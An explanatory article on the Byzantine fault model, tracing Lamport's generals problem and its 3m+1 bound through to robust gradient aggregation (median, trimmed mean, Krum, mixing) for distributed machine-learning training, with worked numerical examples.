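# The Byzantine fault model in distributed learning: omniscient adversaries, node attacks and edge attacks

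## What is a Byzantine fault, and what does the original model take for granted?

A Byzantine fault is one that can make part of a distributed system behave arbitrarily. A faulty machine may stop, send wrong values, or send different values to different neighbours while appearing to each to work correctly. Computer scientists developed the idea around 1980 for redundant computers that had to keep running when one of them broke. It is now the usual worst case for systems in which many machines compute together, including networks that train machine-learning models.

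Most research on Byzantine faults in distributed learning assumes that some of the machines are faulty. A smaller part assumes that every machine works correctly but an adversary tampers with the messages between them. These two assumptions are not interchangeable, even though a faulty machine can harm the others only through the messages it sends. Much of the difference comes from what the original model assumed about the communication links.

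### Nodes, edges and three tasks

A node is a participant that computes and sends messages, also called a process, processor, worker or agent. An edge is a directed communication link from one node to another, not an "edge device" such as a phone. Two nodes that can send to each other therefore share two edges. A complete network of n nodes, in which every node can send to every other, has n(n − 1) edges, so four nodes have 12 and ten nodes have 90. Time is divided into rounds, and in each round every node sends its messages, receives what the others sent and updates its state.

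An honest node follows its algorithm, while a Byzantine node may send anything. In a node attack, the adversary controls whole nodes, including their data, their state and everything they send. In an edge attack, all nodes are honest, but the adversary alters, drops or inserts messages on some of the edges.

Three tasks recur in this literature. The oldest is consensus, in which every node starts with an input and every honest node must settle on an output after finitely many rounds. Tseng (2016), in *Recent Results on Fault-Tolerant Consensus in Message-Passing Networks*, distinguishes exact agreement, where the honest outputs are identical, from approximate agreement, where any two of them differ by at most a chosen ε. Both versions also need a validity condition that ties the outputs to the honest inputs, because otherwise every node could reach agreement by always outputting 0.

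In distributed optimisation, node i holds a cost function fᵢ that the other nodes cannot see, and together the nodes look for the x that minimises

f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₙ(x).

If fᵢ(x) = (x − aᵢ)², the answer is the mean of the numbers aᵢ, so averaging is a special case.

Distributed training is optimisation in which x is the list of a model's parameters and fᵢ is the model's error on the data at node i. Each node computes a gradient gᵢ, the direction in which its own error rises fastest, and the model takes a small step of size η against the average:

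x_new = x − η · (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n.

A central server may collect the gradients and send back the new parameters, or the nodes may average with their neighbours without a server. A single Byzantine node can make a plain average take any value by choosing its gradient, so training that must tolerate Byzantine nodes uses more robust ways of combining gradients.

### Crashes, omissions and arbitrary behaviour

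Researchers sort faults by how far a node can stray from its algorithm. The mildest kind in common use is the crash, which Birman and Joseph (1987) call a halting failure, where a process "stops executing without performing any incorrect actions". In an omission fault, the node keeps running, but some of the messages it should send or receive are lost. A node with an arbitrary, or Byzantine, fault can behave in any way. Lecture slides from UMass Amherst rank crashes near the bottom, omissions above them and arbitrary failures at the top, and call everything up to omissions "benign".

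Byzantine faults include crashes as a special case. A crashed node omits every message from some moment on, and omitting messages is one of the many things a Byzantine node may do. An algorithm that withstands f Byzantine nodes therefore also withstands f crashed ones, but Byzantine tolerance has stricter requirements. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Distributed Algorithms* (2009) compares two versions of the same agreement algorithm. Both take f + 1 rounds, but only the Byzantine version needs more than 3f nodes. Many practical protocols are not designed to tolerate Byzantine faults. Two-phase commit, by which several databases jointly accept or reject a transaction, handles only omissions, as Imperial College London's lecture notes *The Byzantine Generals Problem* point out.

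The definition doesn't refer to motive, and the problem arose from engineering rather than from attacks. In his slides *From Byzantine Generals to Hackers*, Leslie Lamport traces it to the oil embargo of the 1970s. Aerodynamically unstable aircraft would save fuel, but only a computer could fly them. If the computer stopped for 20 milliseconds, the wings would fall off. It therefore had to keep working when its own parts failed, and broken parts can behave strangely. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gives an example from ordinary electronics. Several processors reading the same wire can get different values, because a faulty input unit can send a marginal voltage that some read as 0 and others as 1.

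A designer cannot list in advance every way hardware may break. A guarantee that holds for every possible sequence of messages from the faulty nodes does not need such a list. It also covers sabotage, because it does not depend on why a node sends a particular message.

This is arguably too pessimistic for accidents, since a random malfunction is unlikely to produce exactly the false messages that would do the most damage. Lamport and colleagues grant that protection against arbitrary faults seems "inherently expensive" and that the only way to reduce the expense is to make assumptions about the type of failure. They argue that a system which must be extremely reliable cannot rely on those assumptions. That seems right for an aircraft, but less obviously so for a cluster where a bad training run wastes a day.

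### Equivocation

Equivocation sets Byzantine faults apart from other faults. A node equivocates when it sends different messages to different receivers in the same round. A node that sends the same wrong value to everyone may still spoil the result, but it does so in the same way for every honest node.

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) uses averaging to introduce the problem. Suppose three nodes are synchronising their clocks. Node A reads 10, node B reads 12, and node C is faulty and reports 2 to A and 20 to B. Node A averages 10, 12 and 2 to get 8, while node B averages 10, 12 and 20 to get 14. Their clocks were 2 apart and are now 6 apart. Taking the median instead gives A 10 and B 12, which keeps both within the honest range but brings them no closer together. A robust rule at each node limits how far a false value can pull the result,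 but it does not by itself make two nodes that received different values agree.

Some researchers study faulty nodes that may send anything as long as every neighbour receives the same message. Tseng records that this restricted model is, rather confusingly, called "malicious".

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) proved that a three-processor system cannot tolerate one faulty processor. In a note on the paper, Lamport recalls that people had generally assumed it could. They had good reason to, because the standard technique was to have several processors do the same job and take a majority vote on the results. *The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing* (Barborak, Malek and Dahbura, 1993) explains that 2t + 1 processors are enough when up to t may fail, provided that a single dependable voter counts the results. But when several processors need the result and have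 to act on it consistently, a single voter is a single point of failure. The processors must then vote among themselves, which makes equivocation possible again.

### The generals

The 1982 paper named the problem and presented it as a story about Byzantine generals. Lamport had noticed how much attention Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem drew because it was told as a story, and he wanted the same for this problem. He first made the generals Albanian, but changed them after a colleague pointed out that Albanians might be offended.

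Several divisions of an army surround a city, each under its own general, and the generals can communicate only by messenger. They must decide on a common plan, and some of them may be traitors. Lamport and colleagues reduce this to a smaller problem with one sender. A commanding general sends an order to n − 1 lieutenants, and two conditions must hold:

- **IC1.** All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
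- **IC2.** If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

IC stands for "interactive consistency". If the commander is loyal, IC1 follows from IC2. If the commander is a traitor, IC2 does not apply, and any common order satisfies IC1. The loyal generals can meet both conditions without identifying the traitors.

When every general has a value to share, the generals run the procedure n times, each acting as commander once to send out their own value. Every loyal general then holds the same list of n values, in which the loyal generals' entries are correct. If they all apply the same function to the list, such as a majority vote, a median or a mean, they get the same result. Consensus therefore prevents the disagreement that equivocation causes, but the traitors' entries may still be nonsense, and their effect on the result depends on the function. A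 mean, for example, can be badly wrong even though every loyal general computes the same one.

### The assumptions on messages

In the basic version the generals exchange what the paper calls oral messages, whose contents are wholly under the control of the sender. (Signed messages that nobody can forge change the thresholds, and are a separate matter.) Lamport and colleagues make three assumptions about how such messages travel:

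- **A1.** The network delivers every message correctly.
- **A2.** The receiver of a message knows who sent it.
- **A3.** The receiver can detect that a message is absent.

A1 stops a traitor from changing what one loyal general sends to another. A2 stops a traitor from sending a message under someone else's name. A3 stops traitors from blocking a decision by staying silent, because the receiver can detect a missing message and substitute a default value, which in the paper is "retreat". The 1980 paper makes much the same assumptions, and Pease and colleagues presume that the communication medium is "fail-safe".

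Together, these assumptions make every edge reliable and confine faults to the nodes, so a false message can only come from a faulty sender. Four nodes with one traitor have 12 directed edges between them. The three edges leading out of the traitor may carry anything, while the other nine always deliver exactly what their senders sent. Each honest node therefore receives at most one false message per round, always from the same sender. With m traitors, it receives at most m false messages per round, always from the same m senders. Two honest nodes can trust every message they receive from each other, although neither can tell that the other is honest.

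Real networks don't automatically have these properties. For A2, Lamport and colleagues recommend fixed lines between processors rather than a switching network, whose nodes could be faulty. A3 requires time-outs, which depend on a known maximum delay and on clocks that agree to within a known error. A1 doesn't always hold, because lines fail in practice. Lamport and colleagues count each failed line as a failed node, so faults spread over many lines quickly use up the number of failures the system can tolerate.

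### Why three generals cannot cope with one traitor

Three situations matter when a commander orders two lieutenants, L1 and L2, to either "attack" or "retreat". Each lieutenant then tells the other what the order was.

| Traitor | Commander tells L1 | Commander tells L2 | L2 tells L1 it heard | L1 tells L2 it heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | attack | attack | retreat (false) | attack |
| L1 | retreat | retreat | retreat | attack (false) |
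| Commander | attack | retreat | retreat | attack |

When L2 is the traitor, the commander is loyal and has ordered an attack, so IC2 requires L1 to attack. L1 has received "attack" from the commander and "retreat" from L2.

When L1 is the traitor, the loyal commander has ordered a retreat, so L2 must retreat. L2 has received "retreat" from the commander and "attack" from L1.

If the commander is the traitor, he can send "attack" to L1 and "retreat" to L2. L1 then receives "attack" from the commander and "retreat" from L2, as it did when L2 was lying. L1 cannot tell the two situations apart, so it must attack in both. L2 likewise receives the same messages as when L1 was lying, so it retreats. The two loyal lieutenants have obeyed different orders, which violates IC1.

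Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of this sort of argument because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The obvious gap is that the lieutenants might keep exchanging messages and expose the traitor in a later round. Pease and colleagues rule this out in their 1980 paper, proving that three nodes, one of them a traitor, cannot guarantee agreement even with infinitely many rounds of exchange.

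A shorter rigorous proof appears in the MIT OpenCourseWare lectures. In its version of the problem, every node has an input of 0 or 1, and honest nodes that all start with the same value must decide on that value. Suppose that programs for three nodes, A, B and C, solve this problem when one of the nodes is Byzantine. We can connect two copies of each program in a ring, in the order A, B, C, A′, B′, C′, with input 0 for the first three and input 1 for the primed three. Each node has one neighbour of each of the other two letters, as in the original three-node network, so the programs run. The proof only requires the ring to produce some behaviour, not to solve the problem.

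- B and C have A and A′ as their outside neighbours. In the triangle, a Byzantine A could send B everything that A sends in the ring, and send C everything that A′ sends. B and C cannot distinguish the ring from that triangle. Both have input 0, so both decide 0.
- A′ and B′ have C and C′ outside them, which looks to them like a triangle with a Byzantine C. Both have input 1 and decide 1.
- C and A′ have B and B′ outside them, which looks like a triangle with a Byzantine B. In the triangle two honest nodes must agree, so C and A′ decide the same value.

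But C has decided 0 and A′ has decided 1, so the programs cannot exist, however many rounds they use. The contradiction depends on equivocation, because in each comparison the Byzantine node behaves one way toward its left-hand neighbour and another way toward its right-hand neighbour.

### From three generals to 3m + 1

Three generals cannot reliably agree if one is a traitor. For m traitors, the threshold is 3m + 1 generals, and Lamport and colleagues prove by simulation that 3m are not enough. Suppose an algorithm let 3m generals cope with m traitors. Three generals could then run it by each simulating a separate group of m generals. For m = 2, each would simulate two of the six. If one of the three were a traitor, at most m of the simulated generals would be traitors, which the algorithm can handle. The three could therefore cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

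A group of four nodes can tolerate one Byzantine node, seven can tolerate two, ten can tolerate three and a hundred can tolerate 33. A group of five or six still tolerates only one.

A counting argument helps explain why n, the number of nodes, must exceed 3m, where m is the number of faulty nodes. In Pease and colleagues' general algorithm, a node can accept a value at once if more than (n + m)/2 nodes back it consistently. Any two groups of that size share more than m members, including at least one honest node, so two honest nodes cannot accept different values. The honest nodes must also be able to form such a group on their own, which requires n − m > (n + m)/2, or n > 3m. With one fault, four nodes are enough because the group needs three members and three nodes are honest, but three nodes are too few because the group would have to include the faulty one.

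Averaging and optimisation often need only values that lie close together, but Lamport and colleagues show that relaxing exact agreement in this way does not lower the threshold. Suppose the commander orders a time of attack, and loyal lieutenants need only attack within ten minutes of each other, and within ten minutes of the ordered time if the commander is loyal. If three generals could do this with one traitor, they could also solve the original problem exactly, which is impossible. The commander would send 1:00 for "attack" and 2:00 for "retreat". A lieutenant who ends up with 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one who ends up with 1:50 or later retreats. Anyone in between asks the other lieutenant and follows that decision, or retreats if the other is undecided too. Two loyal lieutenants' times differ by at most ten minutes, so one cannot have 1:10 or earlier while the other has 1:50 or later.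 Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986), in *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems*, obtained the same 3m + 1 bound for approximate agreement and clock synchronisation, among other problems.

### Four generals and one traitor

With a fourth general, the oral-message algorithm of Lamport and colleagues can solve the problem. The algorithm, OM(m), is recursive, and m is the number of traitors it should withstand. In OM(0), the commander sends a value and each lieutenant uses it. In OM(m), the commander sends a value, each lieutenant acts as commander in a run of OM(m − 1) to pass on the value received, and each lieutenant then takes the majority of the values collected. Lieutenants treat a missing message as "retreat" and also choose "retreat" when there is no majority.

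For four generals and one traitor this comes to two rounds: the commander speaks, then the lieutenants compare notes.

Suppose first that the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but lieutenant L3 is a traitor and tells the other two lieutenants that the order was to retreat.

| | From commander | From L1 | From L2 | From L3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | attack | – | attack | retreat | attack |
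| L2 | attack | attack | – | retreat | attack |

Both loyal lieutenants attack, as IC2 requires. L3 could equivocate, telling L1 one thing and L2 another, but this would have no effect because each already has two true reports against L3's one. The same procedure fails with only three generals. If the commander is loyal but the second lieutenant lies, L1 ends up with one "attack" and one "retreat", finds no majority, defaults to "retreat" and disobeys a loyal commander.

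Now suppose the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to L1, "retreat" to L2 and nothing to L3. Having received no order, L3 uses the default.

| | From commander | From L1 | From L2 | From L3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | attack | – | retreat | retreat | retreat |
| L2 | retreat | attack | – | retreat | retreat |
| L3 | none, so retreat | attack | retreat | – | retreat |

If the lieutenants had acted on the commander's message alone, one would have attacked and two would have retreated. After the second round, all three have the same values, one "attack" and two "retreats", so they reach the same decision. IC1 holds, and IC2 does not apply. The lieutenants would still agree if the commander had sent three different values, because each would find no majority among the same three values and use the same default.

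This second run depends on A1 at every step. The three lieutenants end up with identical collections only because each report arrives unchanged.

For larger m, the proof uses the same two cases. If the commander is loyal, most of the lieutenants are loyal and relay the true value, so it wins the vote. If the commander is a traitor, at most m − 1 of the lieutenants are traitors. There are at least 3m lieutenants, which is more than 3(m − 1), so by induction OM(m − 1) works among them, and all loyal lieutenants collect the same values.

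The number of messages grows steeply as generals and traitors are added. According to notes from Imperial College London, the first stage takes n − 1 messages, the second (n − 1)(n − 2), and so on for m + 1 stages. Four generals with one traitor exchange 9 messages, seven with two exchange 6 + 30 + 120 = 156, and ten with three exchange 3,609. Later algorithms need far fewer messages, but the m + 1 rounds are unavoidable in the worst case. A proof on MIT OpenCourseWare shows that this holds even if faulty nodes can only stop.

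### Networks with missing links

So far, every general could reach every other directly. When some links are missing, messages have to pass through other nodes, and a Byzantine node can alter the messages it relays. Dolev (1981), in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, showed that in networks whose links run both ways, agreement despite f Byzantine nodes is possible if and only if the network has more than 3f nodes and a connectivity greater than 2f. Connectivity is the smallest number of nodes whose removal splits the network. These conditions apply whether or not the nodes know the network's layout.

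The figure 2f + 1 comes from Menger's theorem, by which any two nodes in a network with that connectivity have at least 2f + 1 paths between them that share no intermediate node. An honest sender sends one copy of its message along each path. Each Byzantine node lies on at most one path, so at most f copies arrive altered and at least f + 1 arrive intact, and the receiver accepts the value that f + 1 copies carry. With only 2f paths, the receiver may get f true copies and f false ones and be unable to tell which are true. Dolev's smallest example is a ring of four nodes, x, u, y and w, in which x and y can reach each other only through u or w. If u is faulty, it can change messages in both directions, and neither x nor y can tell whether u or w is responsible. Tolerating one Byzantine node therefore requires three disjoint paths, and tolerating two requires five. As Tseng notes, f + 1 paths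 are enough for crash faults, because a crashed relay can lose a copy but cannot falsify one.

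## How can a server train a model when some workers are Byzantine?

Agreement algorithms give every honest node the same list of values, but some of those values may be false. When a central server trains a model, the workers don't need to agree with each other, because only the server combines their gradients. The server must still combine them so that a few false gradients cannot ruin the result.

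Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, studied this problem for stochastic gradient descent, the method behind most machine learning. In each round, the server sends the current parameters to all n workers. Each honest worker estimates the gradient from a small random sample of data, or mini-batch, and returns the estimate, while up to f Byzantine workers may return any vectors. The server treats a missing vector as zero, combines the n vectors with a fixed function and uses the result to update the parameters. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the server is reliable, and that the Byzantine workers can collude and know both the server's function and what every other worker sends.

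Distributed systems usually guard against faults by replicating the computation and voting on the result, but this doesn't suit training. There is no point in distributing the work if every worker repeats the same calculation on the same data. When workers compute different gradients instead, they cannot check each other's results without redoing the calculations. The NIPS version of *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017) lists bugs, network delays and biased local datasets as causes of failure, alongside attackers. Counting a biased dataset as a failure became awkward later, when researchers wanted to learn from honest workers with unusual data.

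### One worker can control the mean

Suppose five workers return gradients with two coordinates each.

| Worker | Gradient |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) |
| B | (2, 4) |
| C | (3, 4) |
| D | (6, 1) |
| E (Byzantine) | (−27, −27) |

The four honest gradients add up to (12, 12), so their mean is (3, 3). To make the server step in exactly the opposite direction, worker E has to bring the mean of all five gradients to (−3, −3). The five must then add up to (−15, −15), so E sends (−27, −27).

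In the same way, the Byzantine worker can make the mean equal any target U by sending nU minus the sum of the other gradients. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no weighted average is safe either, as long as every worker has a non-zero weight. To give E a weight of zero, the server would have to know that E was the Byzantine worker. Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019) point out in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* that this attack is crude, because with many workers the false gradient has to be very large and is easy to notice.

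### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each coordinate separately. The first coordinates in the example are −27, 1, 2, 3 and 6, with median 2, and the second are −27, 1, 3, 4 and 4, with median 3. The result is (2, 3).

The trimmed mean drops the b largest and b smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest, where b is at least the number of Byzantine workers. With b = 1, it drops −27 and 6 from the first coordinate, and the remaining values average 2. It drops −27 and one of the 4s from the second, and the remaining values average 2.67. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin et al., 2018) analyses gradient descent with both rules.

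Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire, selects the received vector with the lowest score. A vector's score is the sum of the squared distances to its n − f − 2 closest neighbours, or two neighbours in this example. Worker B is at squared distance 1 from C and 2 from A, so it scores 3. A scores 7, C scores 6, D scores 43 and E scores 3,486, so Krum returns B's gradient, (2, 4).

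| Rule | Result | Distance from the honest mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (−3, −3) | 8.49 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 3) | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean, b = 1 | (2, 2.67) | 1.05 |
| Krum, f = 1 | (2, 4) | 1.41 |

All three robust rules give results that are close to the honest mean but err in the same direction. Worker D is honest, but its first coordinate, 6, is far from the others, and none of the rules gives that value full weight.

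Krum ignores distant vectors because a simpler rule would be vulnerable to collusion. Suppose the server picked the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Five honest workers report the numbers 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, one Byzantine worker sends 590, and another sends 100. The mean of all seven is 100, and the mean minimises the total squared distance, so the server picks 100. Krum instead scores each number by its total squared distance to its three closest neighbours and picks the lowest score. The honest 2 scores 3, while 100 scores more than 28,000.

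The median and the trimmed mean work as long as n > 2f. At most f values in each coordinate are false, so any value above the honest range is among the f largest, and any value below it is among the f smallest. Trimming f values from each end therefore leaves only values within the honest range. The original proof for Krum requires n > 2f + 2.

| Workers | Byzantine nodes tolerated: agreement without a server | Krum | Median and trimmed mean |
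|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 17 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 100 | 33 | 48 | 49 |

### Why the limit is one half

The one-third limit on agreement comes from equivocation, where a Byzantine node sends conflicting messages to different receivers. A Byzantine worker in this system cannot equivocate because it sends a single vector to a single receiver, the server. The server computes the new parameters and sends the same ones to every worker, so the honest workers agree without relaying messages to each other.

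No aggregation rule can work reliably once half the workers are Byzantine. If five of ten workers report a gradient of 1 and the other five report −1, the server receives the same ten numbers whichever group is honest, so it cannot determine which way to step.

The higher tolerance requires a trustworthy server. Blanchard and colleagues suggest replicating the server to avoid a single point of failure, but the replicas would then have to agree among themselves, so the earlier thresholds would apply to them. The workers can also do without a server. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, note that a complete network can simulate a server-based algorithm with Byzantine broadcast if f < n/3. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, likewise give one third as the standard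 limit for fully connected networks without a server.

### How robust is a rule?

Tolerating f Byzantine workers says little about how accurate the result will be. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced the definition that most recent work uses. A rule R is (f, κ)-robust if, for any vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any set S of n − f of them,

‖R(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over S),

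where x̄ is the mean of the vectors in S. The left side is the squared error if S is the honest set. The right side is κ times the spread of the honest vectors around their own mean. The inequality must hold for every possible S because the server doesn't know which workers are honest.

In the five-worker example, the honest vectors lie at squared distances 4, 2, 1 and 13 from their mean, so their spread, the average of these distances, is 5. The median's squared error is 1, or 0.2 times the spread. The ratio is 0.22 for the trimmed mean and 0.4 for Krum. These ratios are for one set of inputs, but κ must bound the ratio for every set. The plain mean has no finite κ because E can make the mean's error arbitrarily large.

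No rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f), which is one third when one of five workers is Byzantine. Suppose four workers send 0 and one sends 1. If the four zeros are the honest vectors, their spread is zero, so the rule must return exactly 0. But the honest vectors might be the 1 and three of the zeros. Their mean is then 1/4 and their spread is 3/16, so returning 0 gives a squared error of 1/16, which is one third of the spread.

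Ignoring constant factors, *Fixing by Mixing* gives a κ of f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) for the trimmed mean, 1 + f/(n − 2f) for Krum and, for the median, the square of Krum's value. With 100 workers, one of them Byzantine, κ is about 0.01 for the trimmed mean, close to the minimum, but about 1 for Krum and the median. The trimmed mean averages 98 of the 100 values in each coordinate, while Krum keeps only one vector.

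The exact values are still uncertain, even for Krum. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define κ* as the smallest κ that works for a given rule and improve the known bounds on it. With 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, they show that Krum's κ* lies between 1.6 and 8.4; the earlier bounds were 0.44 and 8.7. They also give the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. This variant, which practitioners tend to prefer, averages the vectors with the lowest Krum scores. If it averages 13 of the 17 vectors, its κ* lies between 1.8 and 5.3. The ranges for Krum and MultiKrum overlap, so the bounds don't yet establish that MultiKrum is more robust in this case, although it usually does better in experiments.

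### The error floor

If all honest workers draw their data from the same distribution, their gradients differ only because each worker has a limited sample. More data per worker brings these gradients closer together and reduces the damage an attack can do. Yin and colleagues found that the trimmed mean's error is of order α/√s + 1/√(sn), ignoring logarithmic factors, where α is the Byzantine fraction, s is the number of data points per worker and n is the number of workers. With 100 workers, 10,000 points each and a tenth of the workers Byzantine, both terms are 0.001.

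Workers with different kinds of data have different gradients however much data they collect. This heterogeneity leaves a permanent error. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, measure it with two constants, G and B. Let F be the average of the honest workers' cost functions, which is what the server should minimise. They assume that at every x,

average of ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇F(x)‖² over honest workers ≤ G² + B²‖∇F(x)‖².

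Earlier work mostly used G alone, which excludes even simple linear regression. Suppose two workers fit the model y = θx, one to the data point (1, 0) and the other to (0, 1). Their gradients are θ and 0, so the spread is θ²/4, which no fixed G can bound for all θ. But the mean gradient is θ/2, so the bound with G = 0 and B = 1 equals the spread.

Allouah and colleagues prove that if the server uses an (f, κ)-robust rule with κB² < 1, full gradients and a suitable step size, then over T rounds

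average of ‖∇F(xₜ)‖² ≤ κG²/(1 − κB²) + C/T,

where C does not depend on T. The second term vanishes with more training, but the first is an error floor. With the smallest possible κ, the floor is fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f). For 17 workers, in multiples of G², it is:

| Byzantine workers | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 2.50 |
| 6 | 1.20 | no guarantee |
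| 8 | 8.00 | no guarantee |

The guarantee no longer holds when the Byzantine fraction reaches 1/(2 + B²), and Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better. This breakdown point is one half only if B = 0. With B = 1 it is one third, the same as for agreement, but for an unrelated reason. Here the honest workers differ too much from each other, while the server still cannot receive conflicting reports from one worker.

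They tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with one to nine Byzantine workers and ten honest ones that each held images of a single digit. The median, trimmed mean, Krum and geometric median all failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. A limit of one quarter would correspond to B² = 2. But a quarter may not be the true limit for this dataset, because Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule that attains the smallest possible κ exactly, and a better rule might have tolerated more Byzantine workers.

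These guarantees also assume that workers send complete gradients. Gupta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* that combining compression with Byzantine robustness requires more sophisticated algorithms than simply having workers send, for example, a random selection of coordinates.

### Honest outliers look like attackers

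The floor exists because an honest worker with unusual data can send exactly what an attacker would. Suppose five workers have cost functions ½(x − aᵢ)², and at most one is Byzantine. Worker 1 behaves as if a₁ = 8, and the other four behave as if their values were 0.

Perhaps worker 1 is honest but has unusual data, and worker 5 is Byzantine and pretends to have the value 0. The honest values are then 8, 0, 0 and 0, so the right answer is their mean, 2. Or perhaps worker 1 is Byzantine and invented the 8, in which case the right answer is 0. The server receives the same messages in every round in both cases, so any x it chooses will be at least 1 away from the right answer in one of them, no matter how long it trains or what rule it uses.

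In the first case the spread of the honest gradients is 12, so G² = 12 and B = 0. Allouah and colleagues' lower bound on ‖∇F‖² is a quarter of fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f). Here that is ¼ × ⅓ × 12 = 1, which equals the error in the example. Their upper and lower bounds differ only by a constant factor.

Their proof also lets the cost functions differ in steepness to obtain the breakdown point. The workers whose honesty is in doubt have steep functions, while the others have nearly flat ones that hardly affect where the minimum lies. B limits this difference. Once the Byzantine fraction reaches 1/(2 + B²), the other functions can be arbitrarily flat and the disputed minimum arbitrarily far away, so the error has no limit.

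### Noise and momentum

Mini-batches add random noise to the honest gradients, which spreads them out further and makes Byzantine gradients harder to tell apart from honest ones. If σ² is the variance of this noise, the floor rises to κ(G² + σ²)/(1 − κB²).

Momentum reduces this effect by having each worker send a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)gₜ.

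With β = 0.9 and a gradient that hardly changes between rounds, a worker's average over rounds has about one nineteenth of the noise variance of a single estimate. This brings the honest workers' vectors closer together, so the same robust rule makes a smaller error. Differences between the workers' data don't average out, because they are the same in every round.

Some kind of memory seems necessary. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, cite a 2021 proof by Karimireddy and colleagues that algorithms which ignore the order of the workers' vectors must have an error of order (f/n)σ². Such algorithms cannot connect what a worker sends now with what it sent before.

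Ruan and colleagues prove that momentum removes σ² from the floor entirely under the general assumption with both G and B. The floor is then κG²/(1 − κB²), as with full gradients, and the noise affects only a term that shrinks as 1/√T. They also prove matching lower bounds, which makes this the sharpest analysis so far for rules with a given κ. The lower bounds use a rule constructed to have the largest error its κ allows, with a squared error of exactly κ times the honest spread. They therefore show that nobody can improve the guarantee knowing only κ, but the median or the trimmed mean may do better than this rule. The two-case argument, by contrast, limits every algorithm.

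Their experiments separate the error caused by noisy gradients from the error caused by differences in the workers' data. They trained a small neural network on MNIST with 17 honest workers. When the workers had similar data but used only one image per gradient, robust rules without momentum did much worse than ordinary averaging, and momentum closed most of the gap. When the workers had very different data and used 64 images per gradient, there was still a gap, and momentum made almost no difference to it. Robust rules can therefore reduce accuracy even when every worker is honest. With 4 Byzantine workers among the 17, very different data and noisy gradients, momentum helped against all three attacks tested but never closed the gap. They found the same pattern with a larger network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs.

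Byzantine workers also slow training down. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, separate the permanent Byzantine error from an optimisation error ε that more training can remove. They prove lower bounds on the number of gradient estimates needed to reach a given ε. One noise term in the bound shrinks as the number of workers grows, but another is proportional to the Byzantine fraction, so if that fraction stays the same, adding workers eventually stops speeding up training. Their algorithms match the lower bounds up to logarithmic factors for non-convex problems such as neural networks. For strongly convex problems, which have a single bowl-shaped minimum, the algorithms' guarantees still differ from the lower bounds by powers of the condition number, a measure of how stretched the bowl is.

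### Mixing gradients before combining them

Bucketing also brings honest vectors closer together. It divides the workers into random groups and averages the vectors in each group before applying the robust rule. This reduces the spread among honest vectors on average, but each Byzantine worker can corrupt its group's mean. If 4 of 16 workers are Byzantine and the groups are pairs, as many as 4 of the 8 means can be false, which raises the Byzantine share from a quarter to half.

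*Fixing by Mixing* introduced nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each vector with the average of its n − f closest vectors, including itself, without forming random groups. In the five-worker example, the four vectors closest to each honest vector are A, B, C and D, so A, B, C and D all become (3, 3). E becomes (−5.25, −4). The median, trimmed mean and Krum then all return (3, 3), which is the honest mean.

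A less conspicuous attack does more harm. If E sends (0, 3), its vector is closer to those of A, B and C than the honest worker D's is. Mixing then changes the vectors of A, B, C and E to (1.5, 3.5), and all three rules return that value. D has almost no influence because its data make its vector look more like an outlier than the attacker's.

Mixing still improves the worst case. Allouah and colleagues prove that it changes a rule's coefficient from κ to at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f). Krum and the median have a κ that stays near 1 however few workers are Byzantine, and mixing makes it proportional to the Byzantine fraction, in line with the lower bound. Finding the neighbours takes time proportional to n², about the same as Krum.

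They tested mixing on MNIST in 2023 with 17 workers, of which 4 were Byzantine (24%). The honest workers had very different data from one another, and all of them used momentum. One of the five attacks, from *Fall of Empires* (Xie and colleagues, 2019), exploits knowledge of the honest gradients. In another, the Byzantine workers train on mislabelled images. Without any Byzantine workers, ordinary averaging reached 98.0% accuracy. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy across the five attacks.

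| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

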